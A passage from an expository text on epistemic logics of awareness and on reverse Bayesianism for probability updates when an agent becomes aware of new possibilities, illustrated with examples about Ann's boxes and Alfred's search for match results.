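If c was in the cellar all along and Ann had never thought of it, finding it changes what she is aware of but not the building. In *Awareness and Forgetting of Facts and Agents* (2009), van Ditmarsch and French model agents who become aware of facts or other agents, or forget about them, by quantifying over variables for propositions and agents. In the later *Semantics for Knowledge and Change of Awareness* (2014), an agent can also become aware of herself. Unlike in agent-update frames, no agent has to be added, because the model can already contain the agents that someone becomes aware of.

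These logics rely on awareness bisimulation, which tests whether two models look the same to an agent. The models must agree on the facts she is aware of, and their accessible worlds must match on those facts. *Knowledge, Awareness, and Bisimulation* (2013) defines the test so that the set of facts compared narrows at every step. When the test compares what Ann thinks Bob considers possible, it uses only facts that Ann is aware of and that Bob is aware of at the worlds accessible to her.

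*Action models for knowledge and awareness* (van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada 2012) combines this with event models. Each agent has a set of basic sentences she is aware of at each world, and events can add or remove sentences. An agent has speculative knowledge of φ if φ is true at all her alternatives and at every world that looks the same to her as one of them. This prevents facts she has never considered from affecting what she knows. To have explicit knowledge of φ, she must also be aware of every basic sentence in φ.

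In one example, Alfred is looking online for the result of England's football match against the Netherlands. He is unaware that England's rugby team also played. A headline about "a complicated rugby match" makes him aware of the rugby match without telling him who won. He then finds the football score, which answers a question he already had.

The headline is hard to model because making an agent aware of a proposition can also give her knowledge of it. Suppose q is true at an agent's only alternative, but she is unaware of q and so does not know it. An event that only makes her aware of q immediately gives her explicit knowledge of it, because q is still true at her only alternative. For Alfred to become aware of the match without learning the result, he needs alternatives in which the results differ, and if the model lacks them, the event has to create them. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues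 therefore include events that raise a new issue and make the model more complex. Ann's delivery needed two events for the same reason, because with only one she would have known the colour of c on hearing it arrive.

Ann can become aware of a box without any change to the domains. In a model like Board and Chung's, one adds c to the set of things Ann is aware of and changes nothing else, so the truth value of K∀xRed(x) stays the same. If c was blue, the formula was already false before the update. This agrees with the first explanation of Ann's loss, that someone who finds an overlooked blue box never knew that every box was red.

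*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) builds on awareness bisimulation in a logic where lack of awareness makes worlds indistinguishable. The logic can represent nested perspectives to any finite depth, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks.

### Probabilities for new possibilities

A probability distribution raises the same difficulty, because it leaves no room for possibilities that the agent has never considered. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary conditioning removes possibilities and scales up the rest. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and scales down the old ones without changing their ratios. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as follows, where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after and E and F are any old events:

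π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

Suppose Ann thinks that the next van will come from Adams with probability 2/3 and from Baker with probability 1/3. She then hears of a third firm, Clark, and gives it 1/4. She divides the remaining 3/4 in the old ratio of two to one, so Adams gets 1/2 and Baker 1/4. This rule does not determine Clark's share, which Ann has to supply, as the modeller had to supply c's colour. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to someone who draws objects one at a time and keeps the relative likelihoods of the kinds already drawn when a new kind appears.

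The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that the way one becomes aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If Ann hears of Clark from a notice that it has taken over most of Baker's routes, Baker should lose more probability than Adams. *Unforeseen Evidence* therefore adds a step of ordinary conditioning after the expansion, and reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which that step rules nothing out. Karni and others give a weaker version of the rule that preserves probability ratios only among the old possibilities that survive.

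The objection is stronger when someone else decides what the agent becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who does not know the other party's costs and is unaware of some of their possible levels. The other party can reveal more levels, but the benefit of doing so may depend on the true cost, so keeping the old probability ratios could conflict with that party's incentives. The paper applies reverse Bayesianism only to the cost levels that the principal still cannot rule out after the disclosure. It also requires her to assign positive probability to at least some of the new levels.
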